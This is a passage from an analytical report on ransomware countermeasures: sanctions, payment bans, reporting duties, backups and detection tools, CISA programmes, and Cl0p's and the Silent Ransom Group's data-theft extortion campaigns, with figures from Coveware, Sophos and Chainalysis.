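A gang can change its name in weeks, but it still has to convert its money and rent servers. In September 2021, OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, listed SUEX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had handled transactions for ransomware criminals (the law firm Morgan Lewis, *OFAC Issues Updated Advisory on Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments*, 2021). SUEX was the first exchange on the sanctions list, and the Treasury said more than 40% of its known transactions involved illicit actors. The Treasury added a connected exchange, Chatex, that November.

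Garantex, a much larger exchange that operated mainly from Moscow, shows how little a listing can do on its own. The Treasury listed it in April 2022 and traced nearly $6 million of its transactions to the Conti gang, but Garantex kept operating for almost three more years. In March 2025, the Justice Department and its German and Finnish partners seized Garantex's website and servers and froze more than $26 million. The Justice Department put the exchange's total transactions since 2019 at $96 billion or more, most of them presumably unrelated to ransomware. Garantex's staff had already set up a successor, Grinex, and moved customers' money there. The Treasury listed Grinex in August 2025, after it had handled billions of dollars.

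In 2025 the United States and its allies also sanctioned *bulletproof hosting* companies, which rent out servers and ignore complaints about how customers use them. They listed Zservers, which had supplied LockBit, in February. The Treasury listed Aeza Group in July and Media Land in November. Aeza responded much as Evil Corp had, by moving its equipment to companies with no visible connection to it. The Treasury included one of these, a British company called Hypercore, in its November action, less than five months after listing Aeza. That was much faster than the years it took to list most gangs, but setting up a new company takes even less time.

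Criminals seem to have rerouted their money more than they lost access to it. Chainalysis found that mixers, which used to handle 10–15% of the ransomware money laundered in a typical quarter, handled far less in 2024, after sanctions and police action against several of them. Gangs used bridges more instead. Exchanges that hold their customers' coins received 39% of the money, slightly above their 37% average since 2020, so the most common way of cashing out remained open.

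Criminals also left unusually large amounts in their own wallets, which Chainalysis put down largely to fear of the police. A gang gains less from money it is afraid to spend, but this doesn't help the victim, and ransom totals include the full payment whether or not the gang ever cashes it out.

### Banning payments

Sanctions forbid payments to particular criminals, whereas a payment ban forbids particular victims from paying any ransom. The argument for a ban is that paying can be sensible for one victim but harms everyone else by financing the next attack. Gangs also have less reason to attack a hospital if they know it can't pay.

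The argument against banning payments is that a hospital without working backups may have no quick way to restore care except to pay. Victims might also pay in secret, and gangs might turn to organisations that can still pay. In 2021 the Ransomware Task Force, an expert group with White House backing, said payments "should be discouraged as far as possible" but could not agree on a ban, according to StateScoop.

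Some American states went ahead with bans. North Carolina was the first to forbid public bodies to pay ransoms (Hunton, *North Carolina Becomes First State to Prohibit Public Entities from Paying Ransoms*). The bill's sponsor told a reporter that the Colonial Pipeline attack had made colleagues take notice, according to Government Technology, and the state's House passed the bill unanimously. The ban covers courts, schools and the state university, and also forbids them to communicate with the attackers. The law firm Connell Foley objects that talking to attackers can help victims learn what data was stolen and gain time to secure their networks, even if they never intend to pay.

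Florida's ban took effect on 1 July 2022. It exempts educational institutions and requires state agencies and local governments to report attacks within 12 hours. Other states had trouble passing similar laws, partly because experts criticised the idea, according to The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* (2022). By mid-2024 Tennessee had also restricted ransom payments by public bodies, but private companies in the United States generally remained free to pay (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Dear Mary*, 2024).

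Nobody seems to have published a study measuring whether these bans reduced attacks. Ransomware hit a public university, North Carolina A&T, in April 2022, but one attack can't show whether the bans work. A useful study would compare attacks on public bodies in North Carolina and Florida with those in similar states, before and after the bans. It could not rely on leak sites, because they mainly list victims who haven't paid, so a ban that stopped payments could make attacks seem more common.

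The British government announced a broader ban on ransom payments on 3 December 2026. It would cover the whole public sector and operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). The ban is not yet law, but the government plans to include it in a forthcoming National Security Bill. The government calls the ban the first of its kind, which could be true only of its national scope.

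How well the UK's ban on ransom payments deters attacks depends on whether gangs can tell which victims it covers. Gangs usually break in first and choose whom to extort later. They can recognise a school or hospital by its name, but a private company that counts as critical infrastructure is harder to identify, and the government won't publish the list. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that a government spokesperson did not answer when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell which victims it covers.

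A hypothetical gang shows why this matters. Say it attacks 100 British organisations, 20 of which the ban covers, and a quarter of each group would normally pay $200,000. At Galinkin's rough cost of $4,200 per attack, its profits are:

without the ban = 25 × $200,000 − 100 × $4,200 = $4.58 million

with the ban, attacking everyone = 20 × $200,000 − 100 × $4,200 = $3.58 million

with the ban, skipping covered victims = 20 × $200,000 − 80 × $4,200 = $3.66 million

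If every covered victim obeys the ban, the gang loses about a fifth of its profit. Learning to recognise those victims and leave them alone would save it only $84,000, so it has little reason to avoid them. It would gain far more by replacing them with 20 organisations that can pay, which would bring its profit back to $4.58 million. That would protect hospitals at the expense of private companies, whereas if the gang doesn't switch targets, hospitals remain under attack without the option of paying. Protecting hospitals first may well be worth it, but a ban on some victims is unlikely to reduce the total number of attacks by much.

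### Duties to report

British officials had earlier planned to make victims outside the ban tell the government before paying, so that it could block payments that would break sanctions. Martin found no mention of this plan in the December 2026 announcement. Under the newly announced plan, medium and large organisations would have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and send a second report after 28 days, but they would disclose a payment only after making it. The victim, its lawyers and its negotiator would therefore still have to work out themselves whether the attacker is on a sanctions list. Reporting would be voluntary for small businesses, whose attacks are already the hardest to count. Just over 300 businesses reported attacks voluntarily in the past year.

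The United States is further along but has taken longer. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, after Colonial Pipeline and other attacks raised concerns. It would require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA, the responsible agency, proposed detailed rules in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing them. It then expected to finish by September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

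*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the CIRCIA rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. Many organisations had asked for a narrower rule with less paperwork. In the meantime, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Five and a half years after the Colonial attack, a pipeline company in the same position would still not have to report under CIRCIA.

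Requiring victims to report attacks can give investigators a payment address while the money is still moving, and let officials warn other likely targets, though it doesn't prevent the reported attack itself. It would also produce better counts of attacks, which would make it easier to tell whether other measures were working. But the first years of data would be hard to compare with earlier figures, because a new reporting duty raises the number of reported attacks even if the real number stays the same.

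### How soon the rules reached the gangs

OFAC's advisory, which changed no law, was the fastest of these measures. It came more than two years after gangs began targeting large organisations, but Evil Corp seems to have dropped WastedLocker soon afterwards. It put pressure on the gang through a fairly small number of negotiators, insurers and banks, which could change their policies without waiting for thousands of victims to install anything.

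The effect on ransomware as a whole is much less clear. The share of Coveware's clients who paid was already falling before October 2020, and unsanctioned gangs could still collect ransoms. Sanctions on exchanges and hosting companies could in principle do more, because many gangs share these services, but replacements appeared quickly and attacks reached new records in 2026. The payment bans have no measured effect, and the main British and American reporting duties had not begun by early December 2026.

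Sanctions also work best against large gangs with familiar names. OFAC can't list people it hasn't identified, and a negotiator facing one of the many gangs that appeared in 2026 can't easily tell whether it is new or a listed gang using another name. A cautious negotiator might refuse to pay any unfamiliar gang, which would extend the effect of sanctions beyond the gangs on the list, but there are also more unlisted names than ever that a less cautious negotiator could pay.

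## Backups, stronger logins and detection tools

Security tools can stop an attack or let the victim recover without paying, whereas sanctions and payment bans are meant to cut criminals' income. Nearly all the useful tools existed before 2019, so most of the delay was in deployment. Companies were giving employees code-generating tokens as a second login step in the 1990s, and endpoint detection and response (EDR) got its name in 2013.

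### What each tool stops

Suppose an attacker has bought an employee's password. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) can stop him at the login page, because he doesn't have the employee's phone or token. If he gets past it, he has to move from the first machine to others and gain an administrator's rights. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software may notice this and cut the machine off from the network. If it doesn't, or if nobody reads its alerts, he copies data, looks for the backups and encrypts the files. An *immutable* backup, which even an administrator can't alter or delete for a set period, lets the company restore its files without the attacker's decryption key, but he still has the copied data.

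Attackers have found ways around all of these. In *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, DeGrazia says that some use phishing kits that capture MFA codes, and others phone employees while posing as IT staff. An attacker can also call the help desk, pretend to be an employee who has lost a phone, and ask for a new login. Attackers also try to switch off EDR software or work from a device that doesn't run it. DeGrazia notes that some gain administrator control of a whole network within eight or nine minutes of breaking in, which is too fast for a company that doesn't check its alerts until morning.

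Attackers respond to backups by finding and deleting them before encrypting anything, and by using double extortion.

### Owning a tool and having it work

Most victims in the Netherlands had backups, but fewer than a third could restore everything from them. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues studied the 481 successful attacks on organisations recorded by the Dutch police and one incident-response firm from 2019 to 2022 in *Ransomware Economics*. They knew both the state of the backups and the ransom paid, if any, in 391 cases.

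| Backups | Victims | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 27% |
| Could restore nothing | 78 | 58% |
| Could restore some data | 87 | 28% |
| Could restore everything | 122 | 11% |

About 73% of these victims had backups, and more than half of those backups failed at least partly. The records don't show why. Attackers may have destroyed them, or the copies may have been corrupt, out of date or too slow to transfer. Governments widely recommend keeping a copy off-site, but an industry study that Meurs and colleagues cite found that off-site backups failed more often than cloud backups, possibly because they are harder to maintain. In another study, backups were one of only two measures that appeared in the security guidance of all 41 countries, but official advice differs on how to maintain them.

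Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) has the longest series for later years. Sophos sells firewalls, EDR and monitoring services, so it benefits if readers decide they need more protection. Its latest survey covered 2,158 organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, all hit by ransomware in the previous year. The last two columns below cover only victims whose data was encrypted, and some of those victims both used backups and paid the ransom.

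| Survey year | Attacks that encrypted data | Restored from backups | Paid and got data back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 56% | 26% |
| 2021 | – | 57% | 32% |
| 2022 | – | 73% | 46% |
| 2023 | 76% | 70% | 46% |
| 2024 | 70% | 68% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 54% | 49% |
| 2026 | 56% | 66% | 48% |

The use of backups jumped between the 2021 and 2022 surveys, around the time insurers began to insist on them, but it has stayed below its 2022 level since. As more organisations stop attacks early, those that still end up with encrypted files may increasingly be the ones with the weakest defences, including the worst backups, so the lower figures don't mean that companies stopped making backups. The figures in the payment column rose until 2024 while Coveware's payment rate fell, but the two cover different groups of victims.

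Comparable adoption figures for EDR and immutable backups are hard to find, so we have to judge their spread from attack outcomes. The share of attacks that victims stopped before encryption rose from 21% in the 2023 survey to 41% in 2026, as we would expect if more organisations had good detection tools. But better detection also uncovers failed attacks that would have gone unnoticed. If 76 of 100 known attacks encrypt data, and new tools reveal another 50 that failed, the encryption rate drops from 76% to 51% even though the number of victims with encrypted data hasn't changed. Some of the improvement is probably real, but we can't tell how much from the survey.

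In the 2026 survey, 97% of victims whose attackers got in with stolen logins had MFA "in some capacity". If MFA offers any protection, organisations that avoided such attacks should have it at least as often, so nearly every organisation of the size surveyed probably now has some MFA. That is a large change from the years before 2021, when insurers would cover companies without it. But MFA "in some capacity" can leave many gaps. Colonial Pipeline's attackers got in through one old account that lacked MFA, and a company in the same position today could truthfully say that it uses MFA.

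We can't judge how well MFA works from the 97% figure, because the survey includes only victims. If almost all organizations use MFA, almost all victims will have it too, even if it stops many attacks.

### Whether victims pay, and how much

The Dutch payment rates suggest that good backups help victims refuse. But victims with good backups may also differ in size, insurance and other ways, so Meurs and colleagues fitted a *hurdle model* to the 382 cases with complete enough records. The model separates the decision to pay from the amount:

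expected ransom = probability of paying × average ransom among those who pay

Averages that combine whether victims paid with how much they paid can be badly misleading. Victims who could restore everything paid an average of about €161,000 per attack, counting refusals as zero, while victims without backups paid about €14,000. Backups didn't cause the higher figure. Organisations with valuable data are more likely to keep backups, and the 13 victims who paid despite having full backups paid an average of €1.5 million each. In the model, full backups very strongly affected whether victims paid but had no clear effect on the amount.

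The University of Twente, where several of the researchers worked, announced that victims with recoverable backups were up to 27.4 times less likely to pay. The number is really an *odds ratio*. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The model's coefficient for full backups, compared with no backups at all, is −3.31, so

odds of paying with full backups / odds without backups = e^(−3.31) ≈ 1/27.4

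A victim with a 27% chance of paying has odds of 0.37. Dividing those odds by 27.4 gives 0.0135, or a chance of about 1.3%, so payment becomes about 20 times less likely rather than 27. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from about 8 to 90. Before adjustment, the two groups' odds differed only by a factor of three, so much of the 27.4 comes from how the model adjusts for other differences between victims.

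Among victims who paid, those with insurance paid 2.8 times as much as comparable victims without it, but insured victims were no more likely to pay. Ransoms were also larger when attackers stole data. The paper's summary puts this increase at 5.5 times, and the university repeated that figure, but the coefficient in the paper's results, 1.49, gives 4.4 times.

Data theft did not make victims significantly more likely to pay after the model adjusted for other differences between them, although 40% of victims with confirmed theft paid, compared with 25% of the others. The Record's *Who pays, and why* at first reported that data theft made payment more likely, but was later corrected. All these attacks also involved encryption, so the result doesn't apply to attacks in which criminals only steal data. Most victims of those attacks now refuse to pay.

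### Six stages of a negotiation

In their later study of the same 481 incidents, Meurs and colleagues split the payment decision into stages. The attacker first decides whether to negotiate or set a fixed price, and the victim decides whether to reply. The attacker may then offer a discount and choose its size. The victim pays or refuses, and the last stage covers anything that happens after payment.

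Victims with full backups were less likely to reply, get a discount or pay. Partial or broken backups gave victims no clear advantage over having none. The hurdle model, however, had found that partial backups reduced the odds of paying by a factor of about 2.4, so the evidence on them depends on the method. Attackers were more willing to negotiate with victims who had any kind of backup, probably because those organisations held more valuable data.

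Insurance again had no clear effect on whether victims paid, perhaps because it covers lost business as well as ransoms. But insured victims got smaller discounts, as did victims whose data the attackers had stolen.

Most of the 119 victims who paid got what they had paid for. Three never received a key, eight received one that was late or worked poorly, and nine faced demands for more money. Across all 481 incidents, 17 victims had a second ransomware incident. Two were hit again within days because they had restored their backups before removing the attackers from their systems.

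### What these records can't prove

This evidence comes from observing victims with and without backups, since backups couldn't be assigned at random. A company that tests its backups probably also has capable IT staff and a plan for working without computers, which may partly explain why it refuses to pay.

In the hurdle model, the odds of paying were about 24 times as high for victims who appeared only in the incident response firm's records as for those who appeared only in police records. That difference is almost as large as the effect of full backups. But victims in serious trouble are more likely to call for help, and some hire a firm because they already intend to pay, so the difference doesn't mean that responders made victims pay. In the six-stage model, which accounts for whether the victim negotiated, hiring a firm had no clear effect on payment.

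The data have other weaknesses. Some victims never went to the police, although 62% of the response firm's Dutch clients did. Only one researcher could read and classify the confidential files. The models also leave out the gang's reputation for providing working decryption keys, which could affect whether victims pay and how much.

*Ransomware*, an earlier study by Meurs, Junger and colleagues, used 353 police reports and also found that victims with recoverable backups were less likely to pay. It adds little independent support, because many of the same attacks appear in the later studies. The link still makes sense, because a victim who can restore its files has much less need for a decryption key. We can be fairly confident that working backups reduce payments, but not that they do so by a factor of 27.

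### Free decryption tools

Victims without backups can sometimes recover their files without paying the ransom. Researchers may find a mistake in a gang's encryption, or police may seize its keys, and either can lead to a tool that unlocks the files. The largest example described so far is Hive, whose keys the FBI gave to more than 1,300 victims.

Decryption tools work only for particular strains, and not always for those. Meurs and colleagues cite a 2021 laboratory test in which half of the tools failed. Releasing a tool also alerts the gang, which can fix the mistake that made the tool possible before its next attack. The Avaddon gang listed far more victims after a free tool for its ransomware came out than before. Decryption tools therefore help a gang's existing victims more than its future targets.

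### A list of flaws to fix first

Most organisations have more software flaws than they can fix promptly. In 2021 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, began publishing a list of flaws that attackers had already exploited, and ordered federal civilian agencies to fix them by set dates. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek. By 5 December 2026 the list had 1,814 entries with deadlines, according to *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* on the tracking site 0dayNews.

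Other organisations can use the list voluntarily, but they have been falling behind. CyberScoop reports that a study of more than 13,000 organisations by Verizon, the telecoms company, found that they had completely fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. The organisations had more listed flaws to deal with, and although the list helps IT departments set priorities, they still need enough staff to do the work. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so AI probably isn't the cause of the slowdown.

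CISA replaced the old deadlines with a new directive on 10 June 2026 (CISA, 2026). Agencies now have to consider whether a system faces the internet, whether attackers have exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*. They have three days to deal with flaws that have the most dangerous combinations of these factors. Less urgent flaws can wait 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade. Most listed flaws previously had deadlines of 14 to 21 days, according to the Taiwanese report *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026).

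CISA said the directive was partly a response to AI, which increases the number of flaws people find and leaves less time to fix them (Inside Privacy, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*). Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to comply fully, so it is too early to measure results. Private companies don't have to comply, and their median of 43 days is 14 times the new limit for the worst flaws. In September, CISA also ended its weekly bulletin of new flaws as part of the same shift in focus to the most dangerous ones (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*).

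### Warnings before encryption

CISA also warns organisations when criminals are already inside their networks and preparing to attack. Security researchers and companies send CISA signs of an intrusion, such as a victim's computer connecting to a gang's server, and CISA alerts the victim. Most warnings go out the same day, and some within an hour. A warning may come too late to keep the attacker from gaining control of the network, but it can still come early enough to prevent encryption.

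CISA's pre-ransomware alert programme began in late 2022. In the first months of 2023, it warned more than 60 organisations, many of which stopped the attack in time, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Gets Proactive With New Pre-Ransomware Alerts*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA sent more than 1,200 warnings in all of 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024. The programme was large relative to the known problem, since FinCEN recorded 1,476 ransomware incidents in 2024. In a separate pilot, CISA sent critical infrastructure organisations 1,754 notices in 2023 about exposed flaws that ransomware gangs could use, according to Edwards (2024), in *CISA Helps Critical Infrastructure Organizations Prevent Ransomware Attacks Through Pilot Program*.

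CISA estimates that its first 4,300 or so warnings about intrusions saved victims more than $9 billion. That is about $2.1 million per warning, more than the $1.7 million that the average victim in the Sophos survey spent on recovery. The estimate also includes lawsuits and other costs, but it still seems to depend on nearly every warning having prevented a serious attack. Some recipients thought the warning was a scam, and some attacks would have failed anyway. If half the warnings had each saved $1.7 million, the total would be about $3.7 billion. That would still be an excellent return, since one employee sent all the warnings.

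That employee, David Stern, left in December 2025 after the Department of Homeland Security ordered him to move to another agency in Boston or resign. CISA said the programme was continuing, but people familiar with it told Cybersecurity Dive that it depended on researchers who trusted Stern personally, and that some private groups were reconsidering how they worked with the agency. The 4,300 total dates from August 2025, so it doesn't cover the period after he left. In October 2026, CISA was still recovering from deep staff cuts when it published a plan promising closer partnerships, according to *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026).

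### Current ways in and the remaining gaps

In the 2026 Sophos survey, half of the attacks began with email (26% with a malicious message and 24% with phishing). Stolen logins accounted for another 23%. Unpatched flaws had been the most common way in for three years, but their share fell from 32% to 18% in one year.

Sophos credits the fall to 18% partly to better patching, but Verizon found that organisations were patching more slowly and that software flaws had become the most common way into breached networks. Verizon includes many kinds of breach, while Sophos asks ransomware victims what they think happened. The fall may be real for ransomware, but it is poor evidence that organisations have closed the patch gap.

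Detecting an attack also doesn't always stop it. In the Sophos survey, 61% of victims said their firewall had identified the attack before the ransomware ran, yet half of them still had data encrypted. Someone has to notice the alert, understand it and act quickly. Among all victims, 58% blamed a lack of people or skills for leaving them exposed.

Small organisations have the most trouble stopping attacks early. Those with 100 to 250 employees stopped 34% of attacks before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% for those with 3,001 to 5,000. The smallest were also the most likely to say they had too few security staff watching their systems, at 43%. That share was 29% for organisations with 251 to 500 employees but 40% for the largest. Attackers both encrypted and stole data in 20% of attacks on large organisations, compared with about 15% for most smaller ones.

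The survey probably understates the gap, because it leaves out organisations with fewer than 100 employees. Many criminals attack small businesses simply because they have a stolen login or find an unpatched device, according to Verizon's analysts, quoted in the Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report*. A small firm can buy MFA and cloud backups cheaply, but it may have nobody to check that every account uses MFA or to practise restoring files, and it is unlikely to have anyone watching for an intrusion at night.

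## Five data-theft campaigns by one gang, 2021–2025

Backups don't help against data-theft extortion, so the victim's main decision is whether to pay. The Cl0p gang forced that decision on large groups of organisations five times between 2021 and 2025, using nearly the same method each time. Its campaigns are the closest thing available to a repeated experiment on how fast victims learn.

### One flaw, many victims

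Cl0p starts with a flaw in a program that many organisations use to store or exchange files. The flaw is a *zero-day*, meaning that attackers exploit it before the program's maker has issued a fix. The gang breaks into as many copies of the program as it can before anyone notices, takes the data, and later sends each organisation a separate demand. It encrypts nothing, and the theft often happens entirely outside the victim's network, as Coveware notes.

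Cl0p's first data-theft campaign, in the winter of 2020–21, exploited a flaw in a file-transfer product from Accellion. The attack code reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware's *Ransomware Attack Vectors Shift as New Software Vulnerability Exploits Abound* (2021) explains that the flaw gave Cl0p no way to spread ransomware through a victim's network, so data theft was the plan from the start.

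Patching promptly gives little protection against this method. In the fifth campaign, attackers were exploiting Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run finance and supply chains, by 9 August 2025. Oracle released an emergency fix eight weeks later, on 4 October (Ukhanov, Stark and colleagues, 2025, *Oracle E-Business Suite Zero-Day Exploited in Widespread Extortion Campaign*). By then the attackers had been sending extortion emails for five days.

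### Counting the victims who paid

For most of the campaigns, Coveware has estimated how many organisations were affected and what share of them paid. Multiplying the two gives a rough number of payers. For the Oracle campaign, the table uses the number of alleged victims listed on Cl0p's leak site, taken from Briefly's *Oracle EBS Hack*.

| Campaign | Date | Organisations affected | Share who paid | Implied payers |
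|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | early 2021 | 100 or more | about 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere | March 2023 | 100–150 | about 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit | mid-2023 | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo | late 2024 | several hundred | none recorded | none recorded |
| Oracle | late 2025 | more than 100 | no figure, but very low | unknown |

Almost all the victims of the campaign against MOVEit, another file-transfer program, refused to pay. The payment rate was only an eighth of GoAnywhere's, but the campaign reached about 20 times as many organisations, so the number of payers probably more than doubled, and 2023 was probably Cl0p's best year. TechTarget reports that Chainalysis traced more than $100 million in MOVEit payments to the gang, including 44.8% of all the ransomware money it found for June 2023. The campaign accounts for almost a fifth of the rise in ransom payments between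 2022 and 2023, based on the totals Chainalysis gave in early 2024.

Stealing data from more victims can make up for more of them refusing to pay only while the gang keeps finding flaws that expose thousands of organisations. At a payment rate of 2.5%, Cl0p would need about 1,000 victims to get the 25 payers it probably had with Accellion. Neither the Cleo nor the Oracle campaign seems to have reached that many.

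The MOVEit estimate is rough. Coveware's 2,000–3,000 includes organisations affected only indirectly, for example because a supplier held their data. In *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023), published during the campaign, Coveware expected Cl0p to earn $75–100 million from "a small handful" of victims, which sounds like fewer than 50. Coveware also said these victims paid several times the average ransom of about $740,000. At three times that average, $100 million would have come from about 45 victims, which is a little below the range in the table but more than in either earlier campaign.

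The Record reported that many MOVEit victims quickly paid to avoid scrutiny, but Coveware found that very few even tried to negotiate. These could both be true, since 50 paying victims would be a lot for one gang but a tiny share of 2,000. Companies that paid quickly and quietly would also be less likely to hire a firm like Coveware, so Coveware may have underestimated the share that paid.

### Did victims really learn that fast?

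The timing of the fall is evidence against the idea that victims simply learned not to trust criminals' promises. The payment rate was roughly 25% for Accellion and 20% for GoAnywhere two years later, a negligible difference given that these are rough estimates from campaigns of about 100 organisations each. It then fell to 2.5% within a few months. Hundreds of companies are unlikely to have changed their minds about those promises between March and the summer of 2023.

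Part of the drop comes from counting indirect victims, who had less reason to pay. If we count only the 1,000 or so organisations that Cl0p hit directly, 50–75 payers would be 5–7.5%. Cl0p also sharply raised its demands, which must have put off some victims who would have paid the old price. Many victims could work out what the gang had taken, so they didn't need to negotiate to find out. Being a victim was probably also less embarrassing when new ones were in the news every day.

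The Cleo result is also weaker than it looks. Coveware's figures cover only cases it handled, and it doesn't give the number for Cleo. Suppose it had 30. If 2.5% of all Cleo victims paid, the chance that none of those 30 did would be

0.975^30 ≈ 47%

If 20% paid, as with GoAnywhere, the chance would be about 0.1%. A sample of that size would therefore be good evidence that payment had become much rarer than in early 2023, but it couldn't show any change since MOVEit. The Cleo data was not very sensitive, which gave victims another reason not to pay.

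### The Oracle test

The Oracle campaign is the most informative of the five because several of these explanations don't apply to it. The stolen records were often commercially sensitive, and victims generally couldn't work out what had been taken. Coveware calls these conditions close to ideal for an extortionist and thinks they would have led to high payment rates in 2021. But in 2025, victims' engagement was among the lowest of any Cl0p campaign.

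The gang tried hard to get victims to pay. It emailed executives from hundreds or even thousands of hacked accounts, and sent several organisations genuine lists of their own files. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Apps Exploited by Hackers in New Extortion Campaign* (2025) reports that the gang asked one victim for up to $50 million. A demand that large could explain why negotiations failed, but it doesn't explain well why victims never replied, because the emails didn't name a price and victims would normally learn it only after making contact. Some may have heard about the $50 million demand in the news and decided not to reply.

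The number of victims is less certain. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told The Hacker News (2025) in October that the campaign had probably affected dozens of organisations, compared with hundreds in some earlier ones. Cl0p's site named nearly 30 at first, according to SecurityWeek's *Nearly 30 Alleged Victims of Oracle EBS Hack Named*, and later more than 100. A long list is consistent with few victims having paid, but doesn't prove that few did. If Cl0p listed only victims who refused, then another 33 could have paid for every 100 named, which would match the 25% payment rate in the Accellion campaign. The evidence against this comes from Coveware's caseload. Coveware has warned against paying for silence since at least 2021, so its clients may be less likely to pay than other victims.

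Other gangs had similar results, which makes the finding more credible. Criminals stole data from customers of the cloud company Snowflake in 2024, and a group called ShinyHunters carried out most of a wave of thefts from customer-relations software in 2025. Coveware says that few victims paid in either case.

### Why victims stopped paying

The threat to publish worked well in 2021, when regulators were still working out how to enforce the rules on reporting breaches. Since then companies have learned that paying doesn't free them from the duty to notify customers and regulators, and does little to prevent lawsuits. Paying also doesn't stop criminals from keeping the data and demanding more money later, as LockBit's hoard showed. Replying is also risky because some gangs harass the people who answer, for example by *swatting*, which means making a false emergency call that sends armed police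 to an executive's home.

Most of this was already known when the campaigns began. Coveware's *Ransomware Payments Fall as Fewer Companies Pay Data Exfiltration Extortion Demands*, on the last quarter of 2020, described more cases in which stolen data became public after the victim had paid. A few months later, the firm advised victims to assume that criminals would never credibly destroy the data. In hundreds of cases, it had not found one in which paying for silence had reduced a victim's liability or protected its reputation. The advice was sound in early 2021, and most Accellion victims did refuse to pay, but refusal took about two more years to become almost unanimous. Backups also spread slowly, but they require money and work, while refusing to pay requires no equipment.

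The people who learned from these campaigns were mostly the victims' lawyers and incident responders. They see many cases, so a few hundred well-informed advisers can change the decisions of thousands of companies. Each campaign hit a largely different set of organisations, and an executive facing extortion for the first time tends to fear the worst and want to pay to prevent it. By 2026, though, more companies were gaining experience of their own, because thieves were often taking the same company's data more than once in a year, through different suppliers. Coveware found that companies usually learned how little payment achieves after being extorted once.

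Judging by Cl0p's income, defenders took between two and a half and four years to adapt to this method. The gang first used it around the end of 2020 and earned the most from it in mid-2023, and by late 2024 Coveware could find nobody who had paid. Defenders took longer, about six years, to adapt to ransomware as a whole. The number of victims has not fallen in the same way, because it depends mostly on which flaw the gang finds next.

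### Cl0p carries on

Ukhanov and colleagues at Google judged in October 2025, before the results of the Oracle campaign were clear, that Cl0p almost certainly saw its campaigns as successful, because it had kept running them since 2020. They expected more campaigns, and they were right. In June 2026 the gang probably began exploiting a flaw in Windchill, engineering software made by PTC, according to Kapko's *The long tail of Clop’s PTC hack is just beginning to emerge* (2026). The first extortion notices arrived about a month later. Claims Journal's *Hackers Claim Mass Data Theft From Shell, Philips, GE, Fiserv* (2026) reports that Cl0p claimed nearly 50 victims. Philips said it had contained an attempt on a single server, and Fiserv found no sign that the attackers had reached customer data.

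Nobody has published a payment rate for Windchill, but the campaign might be profitable even at a very low one. Coveware's 2023 analysis used $500,000 as an example of what a zero-day might cost. If MOVEit brought in $100 million from 75 victims, the average payment was about $1.3 million. If just one of 50 victims paid that much, a rate of 2%, the payment would more than cover the zero-day. The gang has other costs, and zero-days may have become more expensive, but almost every victim would have to refuse to pay before these campaigns lost money.

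### Law firms still pay

In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's data-theft clients paid a ransom. Across all types of attack, however, the average payment nearly tripled to $1.88 million, while the median halved to $150,000. A few very large payments caused the gap between the average and the median, many of them from law firms to the Silent Ransom Group, a Russia-based gang also known as Luna Moth.

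The group has consistently targeted American law firms since spring 2023, according to the FBI's *Silent Ransom Group Impersonating IT Personnel through Social Engineering* (2026). Its members phone or email staff, pose as IT support and persuade them to allow remote access. Sometimes the group sends someone to the office to copy files. It recruited people for these visits through Telegram advertisements that looked like ordinary job offers, and its leader estimated that only one recruit in ten was useful.

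These details come from thousands of the gang's messages, which an unidentified person posted online in early October 2026. Martin (2026), in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms*, found about 50 organisations in the records and roughly $200 million in claimed settlements. In one negotiation, members mocked an opening offer of $100,000 as "missing a zero"; the final price was $6 million, according to the records. Paganini (2026), in *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files*, puts the total at $207 million from 27 law firms in six months, or about $7.7 million per firm.

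If the figures are right, one gang made about twice as much in half a year as Cl0p made from MOVEit, and about a quarter of Chainalysis's first count of all ransomware payments in 2025. The totals are the criminals' own, and Chainalysis linked some of the addresses in the leak to known extortions by the group but couldn't confirm the rest. The records show 27 payers out of 50, but the share of all the group's victims who paid may be lower, because the records cover negotiations and may omit firms that never replied.

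At least one of these law firms knew that the criminals might not keep their word. Its negotiator said that its executives had approved $1 million, but asked for proof that the group would destroy every copy, citing the evidence about LockBit. Being willing to pay anyway isn't necessarily irrational. A victim that cares only about money should pay when

reduction in the chance of exposure × cost of exposure > ransom

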